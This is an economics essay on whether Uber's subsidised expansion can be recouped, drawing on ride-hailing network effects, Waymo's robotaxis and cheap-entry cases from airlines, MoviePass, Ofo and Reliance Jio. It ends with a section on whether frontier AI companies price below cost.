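### Have the losses been repaid?

Uber's published operating losses before it went public came to about $12 billion. Including a required return of 10%, they came to $13.8 billion by the end of 2018.

| Year | Operating loss | Value at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.64 billion | $0.94 billion |
| 2015 | $1.3 billion | $1.73 billion |
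| 2016 | $3.0 billion | $3.63 billion |
| 2017 | $4.1 billion | $4.51 billion |
| 2018 | $3.0 billion | $3.00 billion |

Four more years of growth and the 2022 loss bring the total to $22 billion, even without the losses of 2019 to 2021. Uber made $1.1 billion in 2023. If its profit in each of the next two years was four times that year's third-quarter profit, about $19 billion was still outstanding at the end of 2025. At the 2026 rate of $5.6 billion a year, Uber would repay this by about 2030, or sooner if its profits keep growing.

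That estimate counts every dollar of operating profit as a return on the early losses. If only half the profit counts, because the rest comes from delivery or from rides that Uber would have sold profitably anyway, repayment takes until the mid-2040s. But some of the losses came from spending on things other than cheap rides, such as the more than $2.5 billion Uber spent on self-driving cars before it gave up the project.

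Uber may not have that long before Waymo and other new competitors force its margins down. Uber expects to have 700 driverless cars on its own app by the end of 2026, and Szumski thinks Uber is increasingly likely to have to pay for such cars itself. It would then need a return on those as well.

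## Network effects and switching: whether a market share bought with subsidies lasts

Uber can earn back its early losses only if the riders and drivers it attracted with subsidies stay after the subsidies end. Its investors counted on a network effect, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. In ride-hailing, this effect weakens as an app grows, does not carry over from one city to another, and does little to keep people who have two apps from switching. Uber has kept roughly three quarters of the American market against Lyft, but it gave up China, Russia and South-East Asia to local competitors. In several American cities it now also faces Waymo, whose driverless cars have won riders even at higher fares.

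### More cars, shorter waits

Hovenkamp (2025) describes a network good as something people use to interact with one another, such as a telephone service. Ride-hailing is a two-sided market, in which a company connects two groups that each care about the size of the other. When more drivers join, the nearest free car is likely to be closer, so riders wait less. Shorter waits attract more riders, who keep drivers busier, and that attracts more drivers. Thompson, in Stratechery, called this a virtuous cycle and thought Uber's riders gave it leverage in recruiting drivers.

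The first cars matter most, because it takes four times as many free cars to halve the wait, as in the wild goose chase example. If one free car per square kilometre means a wait of eight minutes, then:

average wait = 8 minutes ÷ √(free cars per square kilometre)

The value of a shorter wait depends on how much riders will pay to save time. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024) estimates that riders in New York will pay from $31 an hour in the Bronx to about $45 an hour in Midtown Manhattan. The table uses $40 an hour.

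| Free cars per square kilometre | Average wait | Time saved by the last step | Value to a rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 minutes | | |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | $2.67 |
| 16 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $1.33 |
| 64 | 1 minute | 1 minute | $0.67 |

Cutting the wait from eight minutes to four takes three extra cars per square kilometre, while cutting it from two minutes to one takes 48 and is worth only a quarter as much to each rider. A competitor with a quarter of the leader's free cars is therefore at a serious disadvantage if its riders wait eight minutes instead of four, but a discount of 67 cents is enough to compensate them if they wait two minutes instead of one.

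Rosaia estimates that in New York, doubling the number of free cars cut waits by about 37%, compared with the 29% implied by the square-root formula. Each further doubling still saves less time, because it removes 37% of a shorter wait. Economists often represent this by assuming that users' benefits grow with the logarithm of the network's size, as *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz 2025) does. Going from 1,000 drivers to 2,000 then adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Most theoretical work assumes instead that every extra user adds the same benefit, which makes a large network look harder to catch than it is.

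The effect is also local, since an available car in Chicago doesn't help someone waiting in Boston. A newcomer therefore needs enough cars in one city, or even one part of it, and can ignore Uber's size elsewhere. In 2019 the smaller of New York's two main apps had about 13 drivers working per square kilometre in the areas Rosaia studied. A newcomer could match that density over 100 square kilometres with about 1,300 drivers working at a time. Recruiting them would be expensive, but far cheaper than building a worldwide network. Travellers are a partial exception, because they may arrive in a new city with Uber already on their phones.

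### How much a smaller app suffers

To measure the disadvantage of being second, Rosaia collected data from both apps for two months in 2019. A program imitated riders' phones at a dense grid of points across New York, requested prices every few seconds and recorded the nearest free cars. Rosaia does not say which app is which, but the one with 75% of the trips must be Uber and the other Lyft.

| Average in the areas studied | Uber | Lyft |
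|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour per square kilometre | 59.9 | 21.0 |
| Fare | $19.40 | $19.50 |
| Wait | 3.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Free cars per square kilometre | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Utilisation | 56% | 46% |
| Driver's pay per trip | $12.50 | $12.60 |

Uber carried almost three times as many passengers as Lyft, but Lyft's riders waited only 18 seconds longer, which is worth about 20 cents if their time is valued at $40 an hour. Rosaia's estimate of how idle cars affect waits implies a gap of well over a minute. The study used the waits the apps quoted, so optimistic quotes from Lyft could partly explain why the measured gap is smaller.

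Lyft's disadvantage was larger on the drivers' side. It needed more available cars per ride to keep waits short, so its drivers spent more time without passengers. If a car and driver cost $30 an hour, as in the earlier example, an hour with a passenger cost $54 at Uber's utilisation and $65 at Lyft's. Both apps paid drivers about the same per trip, so a driver took in roughly $25 an hour from Uber and $21 from Lyft, before expenses and bonuses. In the Bronx, where Lyft had few cars, its utilisation was 34%, compared with Uber's 51%.

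Uber's size therefore gave it a cost advantage of nearly a fifth over Lyft, measured in drivers' time, even though riders hardly noticed the difference. A smaller app can survive by paying bonuses or finding drivers who will accept lower pay, but it has less room to cut fares.

### Using two apps

Riders and drivers can use a second app without giving up the first. Riders often compare quotes before they book, and half of New York's app drivers carried at least one passenger for both Uber and Lyft in July 2019. This practice, which economists call multi-homing, weakens the network effect because a driver whom Uber recruited with a bonus can also shorten waits for Lyft's riders.

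However, drivers were rarely available on both apps at once. Rosaia looked for pairs of cars, one on each app, that followed the same path at the same time, and found that only about 4.5% of idle drivers had both apps running. Even this may be too high, because the same test matched 1.7% of cars within a single app, where every match had to be a mistake.

Drivers told Rosaia that they had little reason to run both apps (multi-homing), because they waited only about ten minutes between trips. The companies also made it difficult. An app often had to be open on the main screen to receive requests, so a driver needed a second phone or a paid service that connected the two apps. Drivers had to accept at least 85% of requests to keep a status with extra benefits, and they earned bonuses for consecutive trips. These rewards created a switching cost, since a driver who took a Lyft request during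 a run of Uber trips could lose money. They helped Uber keep some of the advantage that multi-homing would otherwise have taken away.

Rosaia then simulated a merger of the two companies. In the 2025 version of the study, Rosaia estimated that pooling their drivers would cut the traffic they create by 8%, but fares would rise by 4% and riders would lose $77 million a year. Keeping the companies separate but making every free driver available to both apps would cut traffic by 6%, and riders would gain $63 million. So riders can get most of the benefits of one large network without one company controlling it.

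The small rise in fares depends on Rosaia's assumption that the merged company would hold fares down as much as the larger app did in 2019, when both apps charged less than would have maximised their profits. In the 2024 draft, the merged company earned about $155 million a year more in New York than the two separate companies. It would take a dozen markets of that size to provide the $1.83 billion of extra yearly profit in the earlier recoupment example, but New York is the largest in the country. A company that set fares only to maximise profit would raise them further and earn more, but it would also give newcomers a better opportunity.

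### Why an app may charge one side less than cost

A company in a two-sided market may lose money on one group of customers without intending to harm a competitor. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, showed that the company's success depends on both the total it charges the two groups and how it divides that total between them.

Suppose an app charges riders $2 a ride and takes $1 from the driver, while payment processing and customer support cost it $1. At 1,000 rides a day, it makes a daily profit of $2,000. It then pays drivers a $1 bonus per ride instead of charging them, and raises the riders' fee to $4. After the bonus, it still takes in $3 a ride. The bonus attracts more drivers, and the average wait drops from eight minutes to four. The shorter wait is worth about $2.67 to riders, which is more than the extra $2 they pay, so they take more rides.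 At 1,200 rides a day, the app's daily profit is $2,400.

Drivers now pay a negative price for a service that costs money to provide. This can continue indefinitely because it is profitable immediately, while every competitor is still in business, whereas predatory pricing becomes profitable only after competitors have left. The same reasoning applies to individual journeys. In Rosaia's model, it makes sense for an app to charge less for a ride to a busy district, where the driver will soon find another passenger, than for an equally long ride to a quiet suburb.

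Losing money on one side of the market to earn it back on the other cannot explain all of Uber's losses, because its income from riders and drivers together did not cover its costs. Some of the shortfall came from the payments any new app has to make at first to attract riders and drivers. But once a city has plenty of both, further payments bring in few extra riders, except those who switch from the competing app.

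### China, Russia and South-East Asia

Uber's record abroad suggests that a large network is not enough to protect a market share. The company arrived with more money and experience than almost any competitor, but in three large markets it gave up and took a stake in the winner.

| Market | Competitor | Uber's spending | Agreement to leave | What Uber received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DiDi | about $2 billion in losses | August 2016 | 17.7% of DiDi |
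| Russia and nearby countries | Yandex | about $170 million, plus $225 million paid into a joint company | July 2017 | 36.6% of the joint company |
| South-East Asia | Grab | about $700 million | March 2018 | 27.5% of Grab |

Uber's drivers in America were no use to passengers in Beijing or Jakarta, and its competitors had local strengths. DiDi was formed when two taxi-booking apps merged after an expensive price war. Yandex ran Russia's leading search engine and had its own maps. Grab had started by helping people book ordinary taxis, and it accepted cash in a region where many people had no credit card.

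Subsidies did not secure Uber a lasting position in any of these markets, but they did get it a good price for leaving. Investors valued DiDi at about $35 billion after the deal, so Uber's stake was worth around $6 billion on paper, three times what it had lost in China. In 2018 Uber recorded a gain of $3.2 billion from leaving Russia and South-East Asia, which helps explain its reported profit that year. It later sold its Russian holdings to Yandex for about $1.7 billion in all. McGee had argued that a sensible company would buy its competitor instead of fighting a price war. DiDi, Yandex and Grab in effect bought Uber out, but only after price wars had made that expensive.

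The winners paid because they expected higher profits without Uber. In Singapore, the competition authority found that Grab's fares after discounts rose by 10% to 15% once Uber had left, and that Grab had about 80% of the market. It fined the two companies about S$13 million and ordered Grab to let its drivers work for other apps. The higher fares attracted another well-funded competitor, the Indonesian company Gojek, which began operating in Singapore within a year of Uber's departure. The authority's order helped Gojek by allowing it to recruit drivers who already worked for Grab.

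### Why Lyft is still there

Uber never got rid of Lyft, which never became large enough to buy Uber out of a market. When riders left Uber over its scandals in 2017, Lyft's share reached 45% in Portland, according to Planetizen's *An Uber-Lyft Duopoly Could Benefit Customers* (2017), which noted that customers could switch between the two easily. Uber's years of subsidies had brought those riders in but did not keep them once they had a reason to leave.

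Lyft's gains did not continue. Rosaia reports that from 2019, Uber's share in New York stayed close to 75% and Lyft's close to 25%. Two smaller apps there closed, Juno in 2019 and Via in 2021. New York apparently had room for a second app but not for a third or fourth. This is what one would expect if waits get much longer only when an app has very few cars.

Wansley and Weinstein argue that Uber had to keep pricing below cost to hold its share. This was plausible while Uber and Lyft were both spending heavily, but Uber has since raised its fares without losing its lead. Lyft was under the same pressure from its shareholders and raised its fares too. The stable shares therefore show that Uber can hold its position against a company with similar costs and a smaller network, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so against a competitor that does not need drivers.

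### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not have to recruit drivers before it can attract riders, because it supplies its own driverless cars. Riders only have to download an app. If Waymo can afford enough cars in a city, it can bypass the two-sided loop in which drivers attract riders and riders attract drivers.

By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). State data show that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California that September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Growth had been slower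 since the spring, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

YipitData estimated that Waymo had 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cautions that not all of these rides were taken from Uber, because Waymo's service area had expanded and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven or stayed at home. Gridwise data reported in Tidmarsh (2026), *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, show that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with a loss of rides to Waymo, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

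For Uber as a whole, the loss is still tiny. Waymo's 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 were about a thousandth of Uber's 4.1 billion trips and deliveries worldwide, which were up 16% in a year, according to secwatch.observer. But the network effect is local, so Waymo threatens Uber in the areas where it operates.

Waymo won its share while charging more than Uber and Lyft. Around the start of 2026, its average ride in San Francisco cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to the fare-comparison app Obi. The gap had narrowed since the previous spring, when Waymo cost 31% more than Uber. Many riders will evidently pay extra for a car without a driver. Like Uber's black cars in 2010, Waymo entered above the established price and could later lower its fares.

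How far Waymo can lower fares depends on its costs, which Alphabet does not publish separately. In Rosaia's data, drivers received about 64% of the fare, so doing without them could save a great deal. But that money also covered their cars and fuel, which Waymo has to buy itself, along with sensors, cleaning and staff who help the cars remotely. Hubbard reports about four such remote interventions for every 100 rides. Investors are again funding the expansion, with $16 billion for Waymo in February 2026 alone.

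Waymo also has trouble keeping its cars occupied. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Cramer and Krueger found that 36% of UberX miles and 59% of taxi miles in Los Angeles were empty, though the companies may not have counted empty miles in the same way. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that the company may have been preparing to serve new areas. An empty robotaxi takes up no driver's time, but it still uses electricity, wears out and needs remote help.

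Uber has responded by offering driverless cars from other companies alongside its human drivers. A robotaxi company that owned enough cars for Friday night would leave many idle on Tuesday morning, whereas Uber can use robotaxis for steady demand and add drivers at busy times. In late 2025 it planned to have driverless cars in at least ten cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. It expects the 700 or so on its app by then to grow to more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

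Waymo, a competitor of Uber, probably owns most of those 700 cars. It has more than 300 in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, where riders can book them only through Uber. Waymo has been reducing its reliance on Uber. Its cars were no longer available on Uber's app in Phoenix by July 2026 (Kenney, *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City*, 2026). It also plans to take bookings through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the current arrangement a "crapshoot" for riders, who cannot be sure of getting a Waymo when they book through Uber (Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026).

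Uber will keep listing Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta while the companies' agreement lasts, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). If riders move to Waymo's app once direct bookings start, Uber's network will have been worth little to a company that can supply its own cars. If they stay with Uber because it can always send some kind of car, Waymo will have to leave more of its cars empty or pay Uber for passengers.

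## Cheap entry in other industries: when incumbents held on

Taxi owners could do little when Uber arrived, but most incumbents are free to change their prices. In the 1980s, U.S. airlines defeated a lower-cost newcomer by doing so. Other cheap entrants, such as the cinema subscription MoviePass and the Chinese bicycle company Ofo, ran out of money without much pressure from incumbents. Reliance Jio, which gave away mobile service in India, came closest to driving its rivals out of the market.

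### Three meanings of displacement

"Displaced" can mean that the incumbents closed or sold their businesses, or that they survived on lower margins. It can also mean that the market grew and split, with the entrant serving people who had bought little before and the incumbents keeping customers who pay for quality. The difference matters to customers because an entrant has little power to raise its prices later unless most of its competitors have gone. All three happened to some degree in New York's taxi trade. Many medallion owners went bankrupt, the remaining cabs took in less, and the apps carried people whom taxis had served badly.

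| Entrant | What became of it | What became of the incumbents | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Ryanair | Grew for decades | Most survived on lower fares | A lasting cost advantage |
| People Express | Sold after less than six years | Survived | Incumbents matched its fares selectively |
| MoviePass | Closed in 2019 | Cinemas gained customers | Its costs rose with use |
| Ofo | Could not pay its debts by 2019 | Its main rivals were other entrants | Equally well-funded rivals and weak barriers |
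| Reliance Jio | Became India's largest operator | Most left or merged, and the market grew | Deep funding, and costs that fell with volume |

### Airlines that cut fares before Southwest arrived

Southwest Airlines, a low-fare American carrier, grew by adding one airport after another. Once it served two airports, it could easily start flying between them, so the airlines already on that route had some warning. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, used this warning to separate the effect of threatened competition from the effect of actual competition.

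They found 704 routes that came under this threat between 1993 and 2004, and tracked the fares of seven major airlines on them. Southwest had an 18.5% chance of starting to fly a threatened route in any given quarter, about 70 times its chance on other routes. At that rate it would be flying more than half of them within a year. The table applies the incumbents' average fare changes to a ticket that originally cost $200.

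| Stage | Change in fare | Ticket price |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three years before the threat | | $200 |
| Southwest serves both airports | −17% | $166 |
| Southwest starts flying the route | −21% | $158 |
| End of the period studied | −29% | $142 |

More than half of the eventual fare cut came before Southwest had carried any passengers on the route. Fares began to fall about nine months before the airline opened at the second airport, probably because it announced new airports well in advance.

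Falling costs at the airports could have produced the same pattern, so Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for changes in the same airlines' fares on other routes from those airports. They still found an early cut of 15%. The incumbents did not cut fares on equivalent routes from neighbouring airports, such as Chicago O'Hare when Southwest threatened to enter a route from Midway. An airline with hundreds of routes can afford to match a low-cost rival on a few of them, whereas a taxi owner had one meter rate for the whole city.

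Economists had often argued that early price cuts make no sense, since an incumbent can wait until the entrant arrives. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that the airlines may have been building customers' loyalty, perhaps through frequent-flyer schemes, before those customers had an alternative. The airlines may also have hoped to deter Southwest. On 223 other routes, Southwest began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport, so early cuts could not have deterred it. The incumbents made no significant early cuts on these routes, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they behaved differently there.

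If the aim was to keep Southwest out, it usually failed. By the end of 2004 Southwest was flying 533 of the 704 routes, and its yearly revenue had grown from $2.3 billion to $6.5 billion. It could compete at these fares because it spent less per passenger. It flew a single type of aircraft, which simplified training and repairs, and it got its planes back in the air quickly. It made a profit every year from 1973 to 2019. Ryanair lost money in its first years as a small Irish airline, then copied Southwest's methods in the early 1990s and became Europe's largest airline by passenger numbers.

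Most incumbent U.S. airlines survived, but several went through bankruptcy in the 2000s, used it to cut wages and pensions, and then merged. Those cuts narrowed Southwest's cost advantage, which shows that a low-cost entrant can lose some of its lead if it puts enough pressure on incumbents to cut their own costs.

### How the incumbents beat People Express

People Express also had lower costs than the established airlines, but it lasted less than six years as an independent company. Donald Burr and several colleagues founded it, and it began flying from Newark, near New York, in April 1981. By 1985 it was the fifth-largest airline in the United States, with revenue of nearly $1 billion, according to Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986). On most routes it offered two fares a day, one peak and one off-peak.

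Its larger rivals could offer many fares on the same plane. Their computerised reservation systems connected them with at least 20,000 travel agents. Time reports that the airlines used these systems to sell deep discounts, usually to people who booked in advance and accepted a penalty of up to half the fare if they did not turn up. In January 1985 American Airlines cut its lowest Chicago to Los Angeles fare from $403 to $109 and its lowest Chicago to Dallas fare from $265 to $79, according to The Flying Moose's blog post *How American Airlines weaponised data*.

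Such restrictions let an airline cut its price for holidaymakers without cutting it for business travellers, who book late and change their plans. Suppose a plane has 150 seats. Sixty business travellers will pay $300 each, and sixty holidaymakers will pay at most $100 each.

| Incumbent's fares | Revenue from the flight |
|---|---|
| $300 for everyone | 60 × $300 = $18,000 |
| $100 for everyone | 120 × $100 = $12,000 |
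| $300, or $100 with restrictions | 60 × $300 + 60 × $100 = $24,000 |

The incumbent would lose a third of its revenue if it matched the entrant's $100 fare for everyone, but it gains a third if it matches the fare only for holidaymakers. The extra passengers fill empty seats, so the flight costs little more to run. The entrant, which charges everyone the same fare, loses the holidaymakers who were its main customers. An AI company that sells a cheap model alongside its best one can respond to a low-priced rival in a similar way.

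The example assumes that business travellers stay with the incumbent at $300. Some undoubtedly chose People Express, but it offered few comforts, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that business travellers would not fly with it when another airline charged roughly the same. Burr tried to attract them in 1986 with leather seats and first-class cabins. People Express also raised its fares that year, but reversed the increase within seven weeks, according to Time.

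By then its losses had grown from $5.7 million in the first half of 1985 to an estimated $103 million in the first half of 1986. Texas Air, which owned Continental, agreed to buy it that autumn, and Continental absorbed it in 1987.

People Express had other problems besides its rivals' selective discounts. It had expanded into Atlanta and Dallas, where Delta and American were strong, and had bought another airline, Frontier, which went bankrupt within a year. Southwest, which had grown more slowly and chosen its routes more carefully, survived against rivals with the same kind of reservation systems. Selective price matching can therefore defeat a lower-cost entrant, particularly one that has overextended itself, but it does not always do so.

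### MoviePass: more customers, larger losses

MoviePass had no cost advantage. From August 2017 it charged Americans about $10 a month to see up to one film a day at almost any cinema, and it bought the tickets from the cinemas. In June 2018 it announced that it had more than 3 million subscribers and accounted for over 5% of American ticket sales (MoviePass, 2018).

Ted Farnsworth, who ran MoviePass's parent company, Helios and Matheson, expected the service to make money because most subscribers would not use it heavily. The average filmgoer went to the cinema only four times a year, and Farnsworth said that just 12% of subscribers used the service too much to be profitable, according to Benzinga. The company also hoped to earn another $6 a month per subscriber from advertising and payments from cinemas.

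But the offer appealed most to frequent cinemagoers, and it gave them a reason to go more. In April 2018 the average subscriber saw 2.22 films, a rate of almost 27 a year. If a ticket cost $9, MoviePass spent about $20 a month on a subscriber who paid $10, so each additional million subscribers would have added about $10 million to its monthly loss. In the first quarter of 2018 it took in $47.2 million in subscriptions, while its parent's cost of revenue, nearly all of it for MoviePass, was $136 million, according to Helios and Matheson Analytics' *Form 10-Q* (2018). Marketing services brought in only $1.4 million, or roughly 30 cents a month per subscriber.

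The company then restricted the service, for example by letting subscribers see each film only once. By September, average use had fallen to 0.77 films a month, according to Helios and Matheson Analytics (2018). At $9 a ticket, that cost the company about $7 per subscriber, less than the monthly fee. But the restrictions left subscribers with a service they could hardly use, and their numbers fell from over 3 million to about 225,000 by April 2019, according to leaked data cited in Business Insider's *MoviePass' parent company says it lost over $266 million last year* (2019). In a survey the company had quoted the year before, only 20% of subscribers said they would cancel if the price doubled to $20. MoviePass closed in September 2019.

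MoviePass had to pay for every ticket its subscribers used, so growth did not reduce its cost per ticket as it had reduced Uber's cost per ride. While MoviePass lasted, its investors in effect paid cinemas to fill their seats. Cinemas could also copy the idea more cheaply. AMC, the largest American chain, introduced its own subscription in June 2018, at about $20 a month for up to three films a week. AMC had to pay film distributors their share of each ticket, but filling a seat that would otherwise have been empty added almost nothing to its other costs.

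Many AI companies also charge a flat monthly fee for a service that costs them money with each use. Unlike MoviePass, the companies that develop their own models do not pay the retail price for each answer, and they can make answers cheaper to produce.

### Ofo: too many companies with the same plan

Ofo began in 2015 as a bicycle-sharing service for students at Peking University. Customers found a yellow bicycle in the street, unlocked it with a phone and left it wherever their journey ended. By mid-2017 it was providing 25 million rides a day, according to an article by the Beijing business school CKGSB. It raised more than $2 billion, but within a year it faced over 50 competitors. Many companies charged as little as 0.1 yuan (less than two US cents) for half an hour.

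Its main competitor, Mobike, had calculated that it could profit if customers paid 2 yuan for half an hour and each bicycle lasted four years. Bicycles broke or disappeared far sooner, and companies charged less than 1 yuan for most rides until the price war ended. Neither company could simply outspend the other, because the internet giant Alibaba backed Ofo and its rival Tencent backed Mobike, as Fortune (2018) describes.

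Towson (2017) warned that bicycle-sharing lacked the network effect of ride-hailing. Drivers choose where to work, whereas a company can put as many bicycles on the street as it can afford. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Market Expanding or Market Stealing?*, found a different network effect. Each rider leaves a bicycle for somebody else at the end of a journey, so people in a busy area are more likely to find one nearby.

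But this effect did not protect Ofo's position, because most riders had both apps and took whichever bicycle was closer. Cao and colleagues compared 59 Chinese cities that Mobike entered after Ofo with 23 where Ofo remained alone. Mobike's arrival increased Ofo's trips by about 41% and slightly raised its revenue per trip. Some existing customers used Ofo less, but more new ones joined. The study used data from Ofo that end in September 2017. It measured trips and revenue but not profit, and a company can grow this way at a loss until it runs out of money.

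A later model by Zheng, Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Does Dockless Bike-Sharing Create a Competition for Losers?*, explains why none of the companies could easily stop spending. In the model, once one company tries to maximise its market share, the others must do the same or leave. Even if they all aim for profit, profits fall quickly as the number of companies grows. The model suggests that limiting each company's fleet could prevent the collapse. Such a cap might have protected the bike-sharing entrants from one another, unlike New York's taxi cap, which had protected incumbents from entrants.

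Ofo and Mobike together had about 90% of the market, and Ofo's investors pressed for a merger, but its founder, Dai Wei, refused. In April 2018 the delivery company Meituan bought Mobike for $2.7 billion, which rewarded Mobike's investors but left Meituan with the losses. Mobike brought in 1.51 billion yuan over the rest of that year and lost 4.55 billion, according to Chen and Zhao (2019). A merger would therefore probably not have saved Ofo. In July 2019 a court found that Ofo could not pay its debts, and it still owed up to 15 million customers deposits of about $15 each, according to Fortune (2019).

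Cheap shared bicycles outlasted the price war, mostly as part of larger businesses. Meituan kept Mobike's bicycles, and another competitor, Hellobike, allied with the payments company Ant Financial. CNN (2018) reported that customers wanted to find a car, bicycle or scooter in a single app. A bicycle ride may be worth selling at little or no profit if it brings people to an app where they also order meals. Ofo had no such business to support its bicycles.

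### Reliance Jio: free service with a $30 billion network

Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate built on oil refining and petrochemicals, could afford a longer price war than Ofo. It launched the mobile operator Jio in September 2016 with unlimited free service and extended the offer until the end of March 2017, according to TeleGeography's *The Jio Effect*. CCS Insight's *Data* reports that it also spent more than $30 billion on a new 4G network.

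In *A Structural analysis of the Mobile Telecommunications Market*, Parsheera and Trehan show the effects of Jio's entry by comparing figures from India's telecoms regulator for the years before and after it.

| | March 2015 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Active operators | 12 | 5 |
| Internet subscribers | 302 million | 825 million |
| Average data use per month | 91.5 megabytes | 15.8 gigabytes |
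| Price of a gigabyte | ₹200 | ₹10.4 |
| Monthly revenue per user | ₹122 | ₹127 |
| Share of that revenue from data | 17.6% | 85% |

Customers spent about the same as before but used over 170 times as much data. Much of a mobile network's cost is fixed. Once the masts are up, another gigabyte costs little until the network is full. If a network costs ₹100 a month per user, each gigabyte costs about ₹1,090 at the 2015 level of use and ₹6 at the 2022 level. CCS Insight thought a price of around 25 US cents a gigabyte was below cost. That may have been true at the time, but higher use could later make the same price profitable, which was not possible for MoviePass.

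The incumbents found it hard to match Jio's prices for only some of their customers. Jio gave calls away, and in 2015 the incumbents had earned more than four fifths of their revenue from calls and other services besides data. An airline could offer cheap seats to holidaymakers and go on charging business travellers the full fare, but almost every mobile customer made calls. Airtel, the largest incumbent, complained of predatory pricing. India's competition authority rejected the complaint in June 2017 because Jio, as a newcomer, did not have a dominant position, according to Competition Policy International. Bhatia and Palepu, in *Reliance Jio*, agreed that the prices might not count as predatory, but argued that the company's behaviour was predatory. A test that depends on dominance can protect customers from an established monopolist, but it does little about a rich entrant that becomes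 dominant only after the price war.

Vodafone and Idea merged, Airtel bought several smaller operators, and Aircel and Reliance Communications left the market. By March 2022 Jio had 37% of active mobile users, Airtel 35% and Vodafone Idea 22%. The other two operators were state-owned. Jio did not cause all of this. Many operators were struggling before it arrived, and Vodafone Idea owed the government so much in fees that the government converted part of the debt into shares and became its largest shareholder.

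An operator that wanted to enter or return would need radio frequencies and a national network. These barriers are much higher than in the taxi trade, where an owner can take a medallion out of storage, so the surviving operators have a better chance of recoupment. Customers do seem to be paying more. In the quarter to June 2026, Airtel earned ₹264 a month per user, Jio ₹215.6 and Vodafone Idea ₹195, according to EconoTimes' *Airtel Leads ARPU, Jio Leads Subscriber Adds* (2026). These are the companies' own figures and may not be comparable with the regulator's average for 2022. Business Standard's *Jio listing in spotlight as telecom players weigh tariff increases* (2026) attributes the past year's growth to customers choosing more expensive plans, not to a general price rise. Kanchwala's *Reliance Jio, Airtel, Vi May Raise Mobile Tariffs By 12-15% In India* reports that in August 2026 stockbrokers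 expected prices to rise 12% to 15% within months, partly because so few operators remained.

Even with higher prices, Reliance may not yet have earned back its investment. In October 2026 Jio proposed to sell ₹300 billion of shares to the public and use ₹275 billion of the proceeds to repay debt, according to Business Today's *Jio IPO* (2026). Airtel's higher revenue per user also suggests that it kept more of the customers who pay for better service. Of the entrants described here, only Jio saw most of its competitors disappear, but one strong incumbent remained and the market grew far larger.

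### How often does cheap entry succeed?

Famous cases are a poor guide to an entrant's chances, because entrants that fail early are usually forgotten. About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to government statistics, although most of these are small firms that never tried to undercut an industry. In a closer comparison, Christensen's study found that only 6% of the disk drive makers that attacked incumbents with a better version of the existing product succeeded. Most of the airlines that started in the decade after the United States deregulated fares in 1978 had also disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Southwest was already flying in 1978, so it is not typical of the newcomers that tried to imitate it.

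Winners are also difficult to predict while companies are still competing. In November 2017, after several smaller bike-sharing companies had failed, observers widely expected Ofo and Mobike to win, according to Fortune (2017). Just over a year later, Ofo was unable to refund its customers' deposits.

Studying only the markets that an entrant reached can also mislead, because it leaves out those where incumbents kept it away or it decided not to compete. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided this by including every route that Southwest threatened. A study of only the 533 routes it later flew would have missed another 171 where incumbents cut fares even though Southwest had not arrived by the end of 2004.

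## Are frontier AI companies selling below cost?

People who compare AI companies with Uber assume that these companies lose money on what they sell today and will charge more later. Anthropic apparently sold at a loss in 2024, but in the first half of 2026 its customers paid almost seven times what it spent serving them. OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar it takes in, though some of that money goes to training new models. Flat-rate subscriptions can lose money on heavy users, and in 2026 mainly these users faced higher charges or tighter limits.

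### The claim

Axios compared cheap AI to the "millennial lifestyle subsidy", the years when venture capital paid part of the cost of Uber rides and DoorDash deliveries. It claimed in March 2026 that an AI company in effect loses money whenever someone sends it a complex query. Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, gave another reason to expect higher prices, a calculation by Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 to cover what they and others were investing in data centres.

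In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion. Higher prices could supply only a small part of the increase Sommer described, and Gartner itself projected that token use would grow at least 50,000-fold by 2030. Axios also expected AI to keep getting cheaper to run while customers' total spending rose. A customer's bill can therefore rise even if the price per token falls.

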